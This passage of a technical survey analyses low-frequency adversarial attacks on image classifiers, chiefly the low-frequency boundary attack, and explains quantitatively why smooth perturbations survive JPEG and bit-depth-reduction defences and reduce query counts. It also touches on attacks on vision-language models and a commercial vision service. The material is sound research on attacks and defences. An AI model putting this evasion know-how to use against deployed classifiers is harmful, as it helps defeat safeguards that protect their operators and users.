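$$\Big[Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i + \kappa\Big]^{+} + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2, \qquad \Delta = \text{IDCT}(v).$$

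Here $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ on the altered image $x + \Delta$, and $y$ is the correct class. The brackets with the plus sign replace negative values with zero, $\kappa$ sets a safety margin, and $\lambda$ weights the size of the perturbation. To get the gradient for $v$, the attack computes the gradient for the pixel values, applies the DCT to it and keeps the lowest-frequency $rd$ by $rd$ coefficients.

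| Frequencies allowed | Dimensions | Success rate | Average MSE | Typical change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 0.0000278 | 1.3 |
| $r$ = 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.0000694 | 2.1 |
| $r$ = 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 3.2 |
| $r$ = 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 3.2 |

With 1.6 per cent of the dimensions, the attack still succeeded on every image, and its MSE was 2.5 times as high. All the averages are well below the usual success threshold of 0.001. The average is slightly lower at $r = 1/32$ than at $r = 1/16$, presumably because it covers only successful attacks, and those at $r = 1/32$ would be on the easier images.

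The factor of 2.5 may be too favourable to the restricted attack. When Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's unrestricted attack on a ResNet-50, they reached a median MSE of 0.00000022, over a hundred times smaller than Guo and colleagues' average. A median and an average are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the unrestricted attack in the table found images much further from the originals than the nearest adversarial images. A more thorough search might have gained more from using all frequencies.

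### How low frequencies could help a random search

A flat decision boundary allows a rough estimate, which Guo and colleagues do not make, of how the two results fit together. Let $m$ be the number of dimensions that the attacker allows, and let $s$ be the share of the squared length of the boundary's normal that lies in those dimensions. Random noise of length $L$ in all $N$ dimensions typically moves the image $L/\sqrt{N}$ towards the boundary or away from it. Noise of the same length in the restricted space typically moves it $L\sqrt{s/m}$. The restriction therefore improves the noise by a factor of

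$$\sqrt{\frac{sN}{m}}.$$

Restricting the noise to $m$ frequencies makes it more effective only if those frequencies contain more than a share $m/N$ of the normal. If the attacker picked the frequencies at random, their share $s$ would be $m/N$ on average, and the factor would be about 1.

An attacker who knows the gradient, however, cannot gain from the restriction, because $s$ cannot exceed 1. The shortest perturbation that reaches a flat boundary within the restricted space is $1/\sqrt{s}$ times as long as the shortest one overall, and its MSE is $1/s$ times as high.

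The measured ratio of 2.5 at $r = 1/8$ implies that $s$ is about 0.4, although these frequencies make up only 1/64 of the dimensions. Low-frequency noise would then be about $\sqrt{0.4 \times 64} \approx 5$ times as effective as pixel noise of the same length. This helps the boundary attack because the contraction it can make is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions when the noise is spread over all of them. The estimate is not useful at very small $r$. If the boundary were flat, an attack could always reach it as long as $s$ was above zero, but at $r = 1/32$ Carlini and Wagner's attack failed on 44 per cent of the images.

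### Low frequency or fewer dimensions

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested directly whether the advantage comes from low frequencies or simply from a smaller search space. They used a gradient-based attack called the momentum iterative method, which takes repeated steps in the direction of an accumulated gradient. At each step they applied the DCT to the perturbation, set some of the coefficients to zero with a mask and transformed it back. They used four kinds of mask, each of which kept the same number of coefficients, $n \times n$ per colour channel:

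- The low mask kept the $n$ lowest frequencies in each direction.
- The high mask kept an L-shaped strip along the highest frequencies.
- The middle mask kept an L-shaped strip with equal numbers of excluded coefficients below and above it.
- The random mask kept randomly chosen rows and columns of coefficients.

The images were 299 pixels on each side, and $n$ was 256, 128, 64 or 32. At $n$ = 128, each mask kept 18.3 per cent of the coefficients. The untargeted attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels, in either one step or ten. The targeted attacks could change it by up to 32 levels, in ten steps. Each success rate was measured on 1,000 images.

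The low mask beat the other three in the researchers' comparisons, so a smaller search space cannot explain its advantage. The researchers found the same trends when they smoothed the perturbation with a Gaussian filter, or shrank it and enlarged it again, so the result does not depend on the DCT. But both of these methods also favour low frequencies, so only the comparison with the other masks separates the effect of frequency from that of a smaller search space.

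The middle mask sits above the middle of the frequency range. At $n$ = 128, the formulas put its strip at indices from about 191 to 230 out of 299, and the high mask starts at about 270. Between the low square and index 191, only the random mask keeps any coefficients, and it keeps only a sparse sample of them. The experiment therefore shows that the lower frequencies are more useful than those in roughly the top third of the range, but it does not show where between them frequencies stop being useful.

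Whether the low mask also beat an unrestricted attack depended on the network. Sharma and colleagues attacked an undefended NasNet and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet, whose training included adversarial images with their correct labels. The low mask weakened the attack on NasNet when they used NasNet's own gradients. On the Inception-ResNet, it strengthened the one-step untargeted attack and the ten-step targeted attack. It did not improve the ten-step untargeted attack, which already succeeded consistently without it.

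The researchers also preprocessed the adversarially trained network's inputs with methods from the four best defences in a 2017 competition. One defence used a trained denoiser, another randomly resized and padded the image, a third combined shears, shifts, zooms and rotations, and the last applied median smoothing. The table gives success rates for untargeted ten-step attacks. The attacker computed the perturbations on three other networks and transferred them to the target.

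| Networks that supplied the gradients | Frequencies allowed | Undefended target | Adversarially trained target | The same with preprocessing, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three undefended | All | 70% | 18% | 21% |
| Three undefended | Lowest 128 × 128 | 65% | 46% | 45% |
| Three adversarially trained | All | 19% | 13% | 13% |
| Three adversarially trained | Lowest 128 × 128 | 62% | 60% | 57% |

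Low-frequency perturbations did not raise the success rate when all the networks were undefended. When the source, the target or both were adversarially trained, they multiplied it by at least 2.5, or by slightly more than 2 with preprocessing. Against low-frequency perturbations from adversarially trained networks, the defended targets were almost as vulnerable as the undefended one, and preprocessing gave hardly any extra protection.

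The flat-boundary estimate mostly reconciles this result with the noise test by Guo and colleagues, which found a large advantage for low frequencies on an undefended ResNet-50. Sharma and colleagues' attacker knew the gradient, or a substitute for it, and so had nothing to gain from a smaller space on an undefended target. An attacker who guesses directions at random can gain a good deal from a smaller space that contains more of the boundary's normal vector than its number of dimensions would predict, even if the nearest adversarial image in that space is somewhat further away.

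The result for defended networks needs another explanation. RBC Borealis, the laboratory where Sharma and colleagues worked, points out that adversarial training can only approximate the worst perturbation by searching for it, and that such searches almost always return high-frequency patterns. A network trained on those patterns may stay vulnerable to smooth ones because its training rarely includes them. Sharma and colleagues left open whether this is the cause or whether it is inherently difficult to make a network robust to low-frequency perturbations.

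They found no low-frequency advantage on CIFAR-10. Against an adversarially trained network, the attack succeeded on 54.6 per cent of images with all 32 frequencies in each direction, on 46.4 per cent with the lowest 16 and on 26.5 per cent with the lowest 4. They attributed this to the small size of the images, which at 32 by 32 pixels lack the rich range of frequencies in an ImageNet photograph.

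### Dependence on data and training

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that the frequencies at which a classifier is vulnerable depend on the dataset, and that adversarial perturbations are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), then measured how strongly each frequency of an adversarial perturbation affected the network's output.

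On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network reacted mostly to high frequencies, and adversarial training moved its sensitivity towards low ones. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, networks were already sensitive to low to middle frequencies before any adversarial training. Attacks restricted to a single frequency gave consistent results. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks did more damage to the normal network and low-frequency attacks did more to the adversarially trained one, while on the other two datasets the attacks ranked the same for both networks. Shrinking the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures left the pattern broadly unchanged, which counts against Sharma and colleagues' explanation that CIFAR-10 differs because its images are small.

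In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues deleted 90 per cent of the lowest quarter of the frequencies from the training images. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on TinyImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet. Deleting the highest quarter made almost no difference except on CIFAR-10. This suggests that an ImageNet network reacts to smooth patterns because much of the information it uses to tell classes apart is at low frequencies, so changes there can easily alter its answer.

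Maiya and colleagues use "low" for a much wider range of frequencies than Guo and colleagues do. They number the 64 frequencies of an 8 by 8 block, as in JPEG, and call roughly the first half low. In such a block, even the coarsest non-uniform pattern goes from light to dark within 8 pixels. On a 224-pixel image, every pattern that Guo and colleagues allow at $r = 1/8$ is coarser than that. The two groups' results agree in direction for ImageNet, but Maiya and colleagues' data do not show whether the best cut-off is near 1/8.

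Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial perturbations restricted to particular frequencies. Networks trained on low-frequency perturbations resisted attacks at those frequencies on all three datasets. This supports the view that adversarial training leaves networks vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations because it rarely samples them. However, giving more weight to low frequencies in training reduced accuracy on clean TinyImageNet and ImageNet images.

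Maiya and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training also improved robustness across the whole spectrum in ImageNet tests, whereas Sharma and colleagues found that adversarial training gave little protection at low frequencies. The two groups used different training methods, and Maiya and colleagues limited perturbations to 4 grey levels, while Sharma and colleagues allowed 16 or 32. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

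Some work still supports the opposite view, that classifiers are most vulnerable at high frequencies. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites findings that normally trained networks are more sensitive to high-frequency perturbations and that attackers exploit the high-frequency features these networks rely on. Maiya and colleagues object that most of the experiments behind this view used CIFAR-10, where their own experiments also showed classifiers to be most vulnerable at high frequencies.

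### Where unrestricted attacks put their changes

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, asked which frequencies an attack changes when it can change any of them. They ran FGSM and an iterated version, PGD, on four networks for each of three datasets. They split each clean image and its adversarial version into frequency bands with a wavelet packet decomposition, which divides an image into a low and a high band and then divides each of those again. For each band, they computed the cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial versions, where 1 means that the two have the same pattern.

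After the first split, the average similarity was 0.999 in the low-frequency band and 0.783 in the high-frequency band. After the third split, the lowest average was 0.647, in a band that came from the high-frequency part of a lower band, while the lowest-frequency band averaged 0.9996. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial changes are mostly in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands, although they swap "high" and "low" in their closing section.

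Cosine similarity shows where an attack changes the image most relative to what each band already contains, which may not be where most of the perturbation is. The lowest band contains the image's overall brightness and colour, which are very strong, so even a large change there can leave the similarity high. If the change is at right angles to the band's content, the lowest band's similarity of 0.9996 means that the change is about 3 per cent as large as the content, and a similarity of 0.647 means that it is about 118 per cent as large. The two changes would be the same absolute size if the lowest band's content were about 40 times as strong as the other band's.

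A second experiment by the same group is more informative about query-based searches. They attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with a random search that used the network's scores and was restricted to one frequency band at a time. Searching the lowest band succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time, with an average of 182 queries. The two bands where FGSM and PGD had caused the most relative disturbance gave success rates of 63.7 and 82.2 per cent and needed more queries. Searching all three bands together raised the rate to 99.5 per cent. The lowest band was therefore the best single band for a random search even on CIFAR-10, where Maiya and colleagues found greater vulnerability at high frequencies, though it may not be the best for an attack that uses gradients.

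*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested two InternVL3 models, which take both images and text. It added random noise to the images from one frequency band at a time, always at the same root-mean-square size. Accuracy fell most at the frequencies where a separate test had found the models most sensitive to contrast. The design is close to that of Guo and colleagues' noise test, and the result suggests that for these models too, the best band for random noise depends on the individual model.

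By contrast, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) used PGD to optimise perturbations within a single frequency band, with a limit of 8 grey levels. Low-frequency and high-frequency attacks on vision-language models were about equally effective, with results within four percentage points. An optimised attack can evidently find damaging directions in either band, even if one band has many more for a random search to find.

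*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches in the compressed representation of an image generator, then decodes the result into an image. The perturbations are concentrated at very low frequencies and transfer well between different kinds of network, which the paper links to their smoothness. But the decoder also gives the perturbations other regular structure, so the results don't isolate the effect of frequency the way Sharma and colleagues' masks do.

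A network's sensitivity to certain frequencies need not determine how robust it is. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) examines networks trained with guidance from neural recordings, which are harder to attack than ordinary networks. It divides the spectrum into six bands, from below 3.5 to 112 cycles per image, and tests whether changes in a network's use of each band predict its gain in robustness. As the title indicates, it treats frequency reliance and robustness gains as separable. On this scale, Guo and colleagues' cut-off at $r = 1/8$ is 14 cycles per image in each direction, the upper edge of the third band.

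### Visibility at equal MSE

Guo and colleagues report that restricting the perturbation to low frequencies does not make it more noticeable. This is believable for the Carlini and Wagner images in the table, where a typical value changed by about two grey levels at $r = 1/8$. It is less certain near the success threshold, because a typical value changes by eight grey levels there and people see smooth variations more easily than fine static.

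With a limit of 16 grey levels per value, Sharma and colleagues could see the low-frequency perturbations for $n$ up to 128 but not the unrestricted ones. The pictures remained recognisable. Maiya and colleagues describe low-frequency perturbations on ImageNet as imperceptible, but their limit was 4 grey levels, which largely explains the difference. A limit of 4 levels keeps the MSE below 0.00025, while a limit of 16 allows up to 0.0039, nearly four times the threshold.

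Smooth patches of colour can be easier to see than pixel noise with a larger MSE, so the visible perturbations in Sharma and colleagues' pictures were not necessarily the ones with the larger MSE. Masking out coefficients can only reduce a perturbation's MSE. An unrestricted one-step attack changes nearly every value by the full 16 levels, so a masked perturbation under the same limit has at most the same MSE and usually a smaller one.

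Zhang and colleagues also found L2 distance a poor guide to visibility. They compared images with almost the same L2 distance from their originals and judged the coloured patches of one attack, Square Attack, easier to notice than their own perturbations. They proposed dividing the L2 distance by the number of changed values:

$$\text{NDV} = 1000 \cdot \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_0},$$

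where $\lVert x - x' \rVert_0$ counts the values that differ. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) This index penalises changes concentrated in a small part of the image. It does not distinguish smooth noise from static, because both change nearly every value and so get the same score at equal L2 distance.

A better comparison would use human viewers. *Latent Transfer Attack* includes a user study that measures how often each method's images escape detection. A similar study of boundary attacks would need to show viewers low-frequency and pixel-noise images with the same MSE, close to the success threshold.

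## The low-frequency boundary attack against quantised inputs

The low-frequency boundary attack (LF-BA) by Guo and colleagues uses the same walk as Brendel and colleagues' attack and differs only in how it draws its noise and sets its orthogonal step. On rounded inputs, it got close to the original image, whereas the attack using pixel noise had stalled.

### What changes in each iteration

LF-BA generates noise by sampling normally distributed coefficients for the lowest cosine frequencies, instead of sampling each pixel value independently. The size of the orthogonal step also changes, but the rest of the step stays the same.

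The orthogonal step size $\delta$ is fixed at 0.2, so every orthogonal step is a fifth as long as the distance to the original image. The contraction step $\varepsilon$ starts at 0.01 and still adapts. Because $\delta$ no longer depends on a success rate, the attack does not need to test the orthogonal step separately. It takes both steps before submitting the image, so each iteration uses one query instead of two.

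With pixel noise, a $\delta$ of 0.2 is too long for most of a run, and restricting the noise to low frequencies helps. According to the acceptance formula for a flat boundary, with pixel noise and no contraction, the success rate falls to one guess in twenty when the current image is still about 24 times as far from the original as the closest adversarial image. With noise at $r = 1/8$, the rate does not fall that low until the current image is 3.1 times as far away as the closest adversarial image within those frequencies. Judging by the results for Carlini and Wagner's attack, that is about five times the distance to the closest adversarial image overall.

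If the starting image is ordinary static, the current image at first contains fine noise that no low-frequency pattern can cancel. Each accepted step divides the old perturbation by $\sqrt{1 + 0.2^2}$ before the contraction, which reduces the static by about 2 per cent relative to the whole perturbation. After 200 accepted steps, the static makes up only about 2 per cent of the perturbation's length, so the finished perturbations look like patches of colour.

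### How the attack chooses the frequency ratio

The best frequency ratio differs from picture to picture, so Guo and colleagues choose it with Hyperband, a method for selecting settings. They start several runs at each of four ratios (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32). At regular intervals they stop the less successful half of the runs, until one remains and uses the rest of the query budget. The interval is 250 iterations in the first version of their paper and 500 in the second.

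For example, with two runs per ratio, the attacker would start with eight runs and cut them to four, then two, then one. This would take (8 + 4 + 2) × 250 = 3,500 queries, or 7,000 with the longer interval.

Guo and colleagues also tried fixed ratios on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. At the higher ratios, the average MSE dropped rapidly for the first 2,500 iterations and then stalled. At the lower ratios, it fell more slowly but kept falling. The acceptance formula gives a reason for the stall, since a fixed $\delta$ of 0.2 becomes too long sooner when the noise has more dimensions. Without contraction, the success rate drops to one in twenty at 6 times the minimum distance within the allowed frequencies when $r = 1/4$, and at 1.2 times when $r = 1/32$. The formula doesn't explain the slow start at low ratios. Perhaps a minority of photographs with very few adversarial directions at those frequencies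 kept the average high.

Hyperband chooses the ratio based on queries to the whole pipeline. If the pipeline includes a rounding step, runs whose noise rounding removes make less progress, and Hyperband discards them. The attacker therefore gets a ratio suited to the defence without knowing which defence is in place.

### Why smooth noise survives JPEG

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, while LF-BA builds its noise from waves that run across all 224. A whole-image pattern with frequency $j$ has $j$ half-waves in 224 pixels, and a block pattern with frequency $k$ has $k$ half-waves in 8. They have the same wavelength when

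$$\frac{j}{224} = \frac{k}{8}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad j = 28k.$$

At $r = 1/8$ the highest frequency is $j = 27$, just below that of the first non-uniform block pattern. Within a block, the noise is therefore mostly a uniform shift with a gentle slope. JPEG stores both with its smallest rounding steps.

In the earlier example, where the current image has an MSE of 0.001 and $\delta$ is 0.2, the noise changes a typical value by 1.6 grey levels. In a block of 64 pixels, the noise has a length of 1.6 × 8, or about 13, whatever its frequency. Pixel noise is spread over all 64 block coefficients and changes each by about 1.6. Noise at $r = 1/8$ has the same energy in 1/64 as many whole-image coefficients, so each is about eight times larger. If all the noise in a block went into the block average, that coefficient would change by about 13, which is more than its quantisation step of 8 at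 quality 75.

Some of the noise goes into the slopes, so 13 is slightly too high. Averaged over the allowed frequencies, about 60 per cent of the noise's squared length is in the block average and another 36 per cent is in the three neighbouring coefficients. The block average therefore changes by about 10. The two coefficients for the simplest slopes change by about 5 each, and their quantisation steps are 6. If the original coefficients are spread evenly between their rounding thresholds, about 70 per cent of blocks get a new average. The rounding error in that average is typically 3.3, a third of the intended change.

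*Feature Distillation* (2018), which proposes a modified JPEG as a defence, explains when quantisation removes a perturbation. The DCT is linear, so each coefficient of an altered image is the original coefficient plus the perturbation's. Ideally, rounding removes the perturbation's coefficient if it is smaller than the quantisation step. Low-frequency noise at $\delta = 0.2$, however, typically changes the block average by more than a full step.

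The margin is smaller for colour images because LF-BA draws its noise independently for red, green and blue, and the three partly cancel when JPEG combines them into brightness. The brightness noise is about two thirds as large, which cuts the typical change in the block average from 10 to about 7. JPEG also stores the remaining colour noise at lower resolution.

The length of the step matters as much as its smoothness. At the original attack's starting value of $\delta = 0.01$, low-frequency noise would change the block average by about 0.5, a sixteenth of a quantisation step, so JPEG would leave most block averages unchanged.

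In the first version of their paper, Guo and colleagues compared noise before and after JPEG compression for $r = 1/32$, for $r = 1/2$ and for pixel noise, and found that low-frequency noise survived better than pixel noise. The block arithmetic predicts that survival declines gradually across the three cases. At $r = 1/32$, nearly all the noise falls on the block average. At $r = 1/2$, it spreads over roughly sixteen coefficients and changes each by about 3, while the quantisation steps are 5 to 15. Pixel noise changes each coefficient by only 1.6, and also falls on the coefficients with the largest steps, up to 61.

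More recent evidence comes from *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which adds adversarial perturbations to personal photographs to prevent others from training a deepfake generator on them. The method puts the perturbation's energy at low and middle frequencies, and the perturbation keeps its structure after compression at quality 75 and even 50. The perturbed images differ from the originals by an MSE of about 0.0005, similar to the distances LF-BA reaches.

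*Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that the JPEG table is designed to preserve low frequencies. A defender could round them more coarsely, but this would probably reduce accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs.

### Why fewer grey levels also let smooth noise through

Guo and colleagues expected low-frequency perturbations to get past these defences because denoising transformations rarely act on low frequencies. This fits JPEG, but bit-depth reduction rounds each value without regard to its neighbours, so it is not a low-pass filter and cannot treat smooth and fine changes differently. They measured the perturbations' survival only under JPEG, and no experiment has directly confirmed this reasoning about bit-depth reduction.

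The reasoning relies on the same effect as dithering, in which a printer produces grey from black dots by varying how many it prints in each area. Suppose the values in a textured patch are spread evenly between the 3-bit thresholds and the attack raises every value by 1.6 grey levels. About 4.4 per cent of the values cross a threshold and jump by 36.4 levels, while the rest stay the same. The average over the patch rises by 1.6, so quantisation preserves the smooth change as a local average.

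Pixel noise causes just as many jumps, but some go up and others down, so they largely cancel within the patch.

Rounding also adds an error of about 6.7 levels for a typical value at $\delta = 0.2$. If the errors of neighbouring pixels are independent, they spread evenly over all frequencies, so only 1/64 of their squared length, or an eighth of their length, falls within the frequencies that LF-BA uses at $r = 1/8$.

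| Change within the lowest eighth of the frequencies | Intended change | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency noise, $\delta$ = 0.2 | 1.6 levels | 0.84 levels |
| Pixel noise, $\delta$ = 0.2 | 0.2 levels | 0.84 levels |
| Low-frequency noise, $\delta$ = 0.01 | 0.08 levels | 0.19 levels |

With smooth noise and long steps, the intended change is about twice the rounding error at these frequencies. With pixel noise, it is only about a quarter of the error. With smooth noise and short steps, it is larger relative to the error than with pixel noise but still smaller than the error, so the attack also needs a large $\delta$ against bit-depth reduction.

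Most of the rounding error remains in the image as high-frequency noise, so the argument also depends on the network reacting only weakly to such noise. This is plausible for ImageNet networks, but less so for the CIFAR-10 networks that are more sensitive to high frequencies.

The dithering argument fails in flat regions such as a clear sky, because the local average after quantisation does not rise by the same amount as the input. Suppose every value in one colour channel of the sky is 180. The nearest thresholds are at 163.9 and 200.4, so raising the whole sky by 1.6 levels has no effect. If every value is 199.5 instead, the same change pushes the whole sky over a threshold, and the network's input there rises by 36.4 levels.

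The perturbation already in the current image does not solve the problem, because LF-BA's perturbation is smooth and tends to move large parts of the sky together. At an MSE of 0.001, it changes a typical value by 8 levels. Fine static of that size could spread the sky's values between thresholds.

A sky that brightens gradually is less of an obstacle. Suppose its values rise steadily from 170 to 210 over 224 rows. Rounding turns this into two flat bands, with an edge where the original values pass 200.4. Raising the sky by 1.6 levels moves the edge by nine rows. This changes the rounded sky by about 1.5 levels on average, but the change is all within those nine rows.

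The problem is much smaller under JPEG for either sky. At quality 75, JPEG stores each block's average brightness to the nearest grey level, so a rise of 1.6 changes the stored average by one or two levels. If this reasoning is right, LF-BA should do worse at 3 bits on photographs with large flat areas than on textured ones, and the difference should be smaller under JPEG. Sorting the test photographs by texture would be a simple way to check this.

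### Results on ResNet-50

The first version of Guo and colleagues' paper gives LF-BA's average MSE after 4,000 iterations (4,000 queries). The last column is the MSE of the pixel-noise attack with $\delta = 0.2$ divided by that of LF-BA.

| Transformation | Average MSE of LF-BA | Typical change | Pixel-noise MSE relative to LF-BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000527 | 5.9 grey levels | 4.2 times |
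| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.000868 | 7.5 grey levels | 9.6 times |
| 3 bits per value | 0.00101 | 8.1 grey levels | 8.5 times |
| Total variation minimisation | 0.000543 | 5.9 grey levels | 5.2 times |

Rounding still hindered the attack. JPEG raised LF-BA's MSE by 65 per cent, and bit-depth reduction raised it by 92 per cent. With pixel noise and the usual small $\delta$, the MSE had risen more than tenfold. Total variation minimisation made almost no difference to LF-BA, as expected for a transformation that removes fine detail without rounding.

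The average was below the success threshold of 0.001 under JPEG and almost exactly 0.001 at 3 bits. An average does not show how many individual attacks succeeded, because a few hard photographs can raise it considerably. Guo and colleagues write that LF-BA succeeds "with high probability" on defended networks, but both attacks failed on one of their example photographs. Such a photograph may have no adversarial image within the threshold, or the search may have missed one.

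The second version reports an average MSE of about 0.001 for both JPEG and bit-depth reduction after 30,000 queries. This is hard to reconcile with the first version, where the attack came about as close after 4,000. The two versions may have used different photographs or counted the parallel runs differently. The attack seems to slow down greatly near the threshold against these defences, and the extra queries in the second version brought no obvious gain.

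### Four times or ten times fewer queries

On the undefended network, LF-BA needed a median of 1,128 queries to reach the success threshold and pixel noise needed 4,020, a ratio of 3.6 that Guo and colleagues round to "almost 4x". Elsewhere they call the saving an order of magnitude, because LF-BA needed fewer than 3,000 queries to match the average MSE that pixel noise reached after 30,000.

Both statements come from comparisons of the same two attacks, but the comparisons measure progress to different points. Many photographs reach the threshold early in a run, when pixel noise is still making good progress. The second comparison continues until pixel noise is making very little progress. It also uses the average MSE, which gives more weight to difficult photographs. The median covers only attacks that reached the threshold, so it leaves out failures.

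A third comparison falls between these two. To reach an average L2 distance of 6.98, about half the threshold distance, LF-BA needed 2,926 queries on average, while pixel noise needed 14,217, or 4.9 times as many. Guo and colleagues chose this distance to compare LF-BA with Opt-attack, another label-only method, whose own paper reports 71,100 queries. They also call this 24-fold saving an order of magnitude, but it is measured against Opt-attack rather than pixel noise.

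Part of the fourfold saving in queries is unrelated to frequency. Pixel noise uses two queries per iteration, so its median of 4,020 queries is 2,010 iterations, about 1.8 times the 1,128 that LF-BA needed. The other factor of two comes from skipping the separate test of the orthogonal step, which a pixel-noise attack with a fixed $\delta$ could also skip.

Hyperband makes the query count harder to interpret. The paper describes the query budget as covering all the parallel runs. With two runs at each ratio, 1,128 queries would give each of the eight runs only 141 iterations, which is very few for reaching the threshold. If the median covers only the winning run, the attacker would have made about 6,300 queries under the second version's halving schedule, more than the pixel-noise attack needed. An attacker who fixed $r$ in advance would avoid the extra queries but might pick a poor ratio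 for some pictures.

### Separating the causes

LF-BA's success on rounded inputs could have four causes: its noise survives rounding, it searches fewer dimensions, it takes larger orthogonal steps, and the network is more sensitive to smooth patterns. The experiments distinguish some of these causes better than others.

The effect of larger steps is the easiest to isolate, because the first version also ran the pixel-noise attack with $\delta = 0.2$. Comparing LF-BA with that run shows how much low-frequency noise helps at the same step size. On the undefended network, this benefit cannot come from surviving a defence. If the same benefit carried over to rounded inputs, any further improvement there would have to come from how the noise interacts with rounding.

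| Factor by which the average MSE fell | JPEG | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Longer orthogonal steps, still with pixel noise | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Low-frequency noise, as measured without a defence | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Additional benefit of low-frequency noise on rounded inputs | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| All changes together | 22 | 20 |

By this estimate, the ability of low-frequency noise to survive rounding accounts for a factor of about two, and most of the improvement comes from changes that also help without rounding. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the effects multiply and that low-frequency noise has the same general advantage with and without rounding. Only LF-BA's settings were tuned with Hyperband, which inflates the second row. The pixel-noise attack had also made little progress on rounded inputs, so its MSE partly reflects its starting point.

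The benefit of larger steps also depends on the low-frequency noise, although the table makes it look like a separate improvement. On the undefended network, increasing $\delta$ made the pixel-noise attack worse. Low-frequency noise makes a $\delta$ of 0.2 practical close to the original, and the large $\delta$ gets the noise past the rounding thresholds. Testing low-frequency noise at $\delta = 0.01$ on rounded inputs would show how well the attack works with smoothness alone. It should do badly, given the arithmetic for both kinds of rounding.

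The effects of using fewer dimensions and of the network's greater sensitivity are harder to separate. Under the flat-boundary estimate, restricting the attack to randomly chosen dimensions does not help, so the reduction helps only because LF-BA keeps dimensions to which the network is unusually sensitive.

In Guo and colleagues' test with random noise, low-frequency noise changed the label more often at equal MSE, which supports greater sensitivity to low frequencies. The second version of their paper draws this noise uniformly from a sphere, which removes the bias that coefficients between 0 and 1 would have introduced. The mask experiment by Sharma and colleagues separates the effect of frequency from that of the number of dimensions more cleanly, but it used gradients. No similar test of the boundary attack compares low frequencies with an equal number of high or random ones.

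A second attack in Guo and colleagues' paper separates the effect of the noise distribution from that of the step size. They restricted NES, which uses the network's scores, to low-frequency noise at $r = 1/2$ and left its other settings unchanged. On an undefended ResNet-50, the median number of queries for a successful targeted attack fell from 22,389 to 12,444. Low-frequency noise can therefore nearly halve the number of queries, even without longer steps or a defence to get around.

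Sitawarin and colleagues provide evidence that searching fewer dimensions is not enough by itself to overcome rounding. They tested QEBA, a label-only attack that estimates the boundary's direction within a smaller space, on a ResNet-18. Its average L2 distance for targeted attacks rose from 19.1 without preprocessing to 56.4 with 4-bit rounding and 52.7 with JPEG at quality 60. For HopSkipJump, which searches all dimensions, the distance rose from 32.2 to 63.7 and 63.2 respectively. QEBA's distances were still smaller, but they nearly tripled while HopSkipJump's roughly doubled. QEBA can use low frequencies or other small spaces, so this result is better evidence about reducing dimensions in general than about smooth noise.

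### Google Cloud Vision and newer networks

Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, an online service that listed concepts for a picture, with a confidence for each. The attack used only the top concept. It succeeded if it replaced that concept with one not on the original list, at an MSE of no more than 0.001. In their example, LF-BA changed the top concept of a dog photograph from "dog breed" to "close-up". The perturbation was fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries, while the attack with pixel noise had not found a small enough one after 8,000. This showed that the attack could work on a commercial service of the time, but the service may have changed since, and a demonstration on selected pictures gives no success rate.

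No published work appears to replicate LF-BA's results against quantised inputs on current models. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) reports that the ordinary boundary attack failed against every preprocessing defence the paper tested, including bit-depth reduction. The paper seems to have applied the defences to finished adversarial images, so it does not test whether a low-frequency attack would succeed if its search queried the defended pipeline.

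The closest evidence on newer networks comes from a different attack, tested without quantised inputs. Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024), in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers*, attacked networks that divide a picture into patches and process them together. Their attack, AdvViT+, changes only the lowest 3 by 3 frequencies in each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Its finest pattern has about the same wavelength as LF-BA's finest pattern at $r = 1/8$, but the perturbation varies independently in each patch.

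On 100 ImageNet photographs, AdvViT+ succeeded within an L2 distance of 5 more often than the unrestricted attack it builds on, against five of the six transformers. The success rate rose from 45 to 72 per cent on DeiT-S but stayed at 34 per cent on Swin-S. On the older ResNet-50, the restriction reduced it from 67 to 58 per cent. AdvViT+ also gives more weight to patches with a lot of detail, so frequency alone may not explain the gains. Zhou and colleagues found that 16-pixel patches, which they say match the transformers' own, worked better than patches of 8 or 20 pixels. The best smooth noise for these networks may therefore have to follow the patch grid, unlike LF-BA's whole-image waves.

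## Other decision-based attacks that search low frequencies

Several other label-only attacks also favour smooth perturbations. Some keep the boundary attack's random walk and change only its noise. Others use the labels of many small test perturbations to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, then take a longer step in that direction. On quantised inputs, both kinds depend heavily on how far they move the image between queries.

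### Perlin noise in the boundary attack

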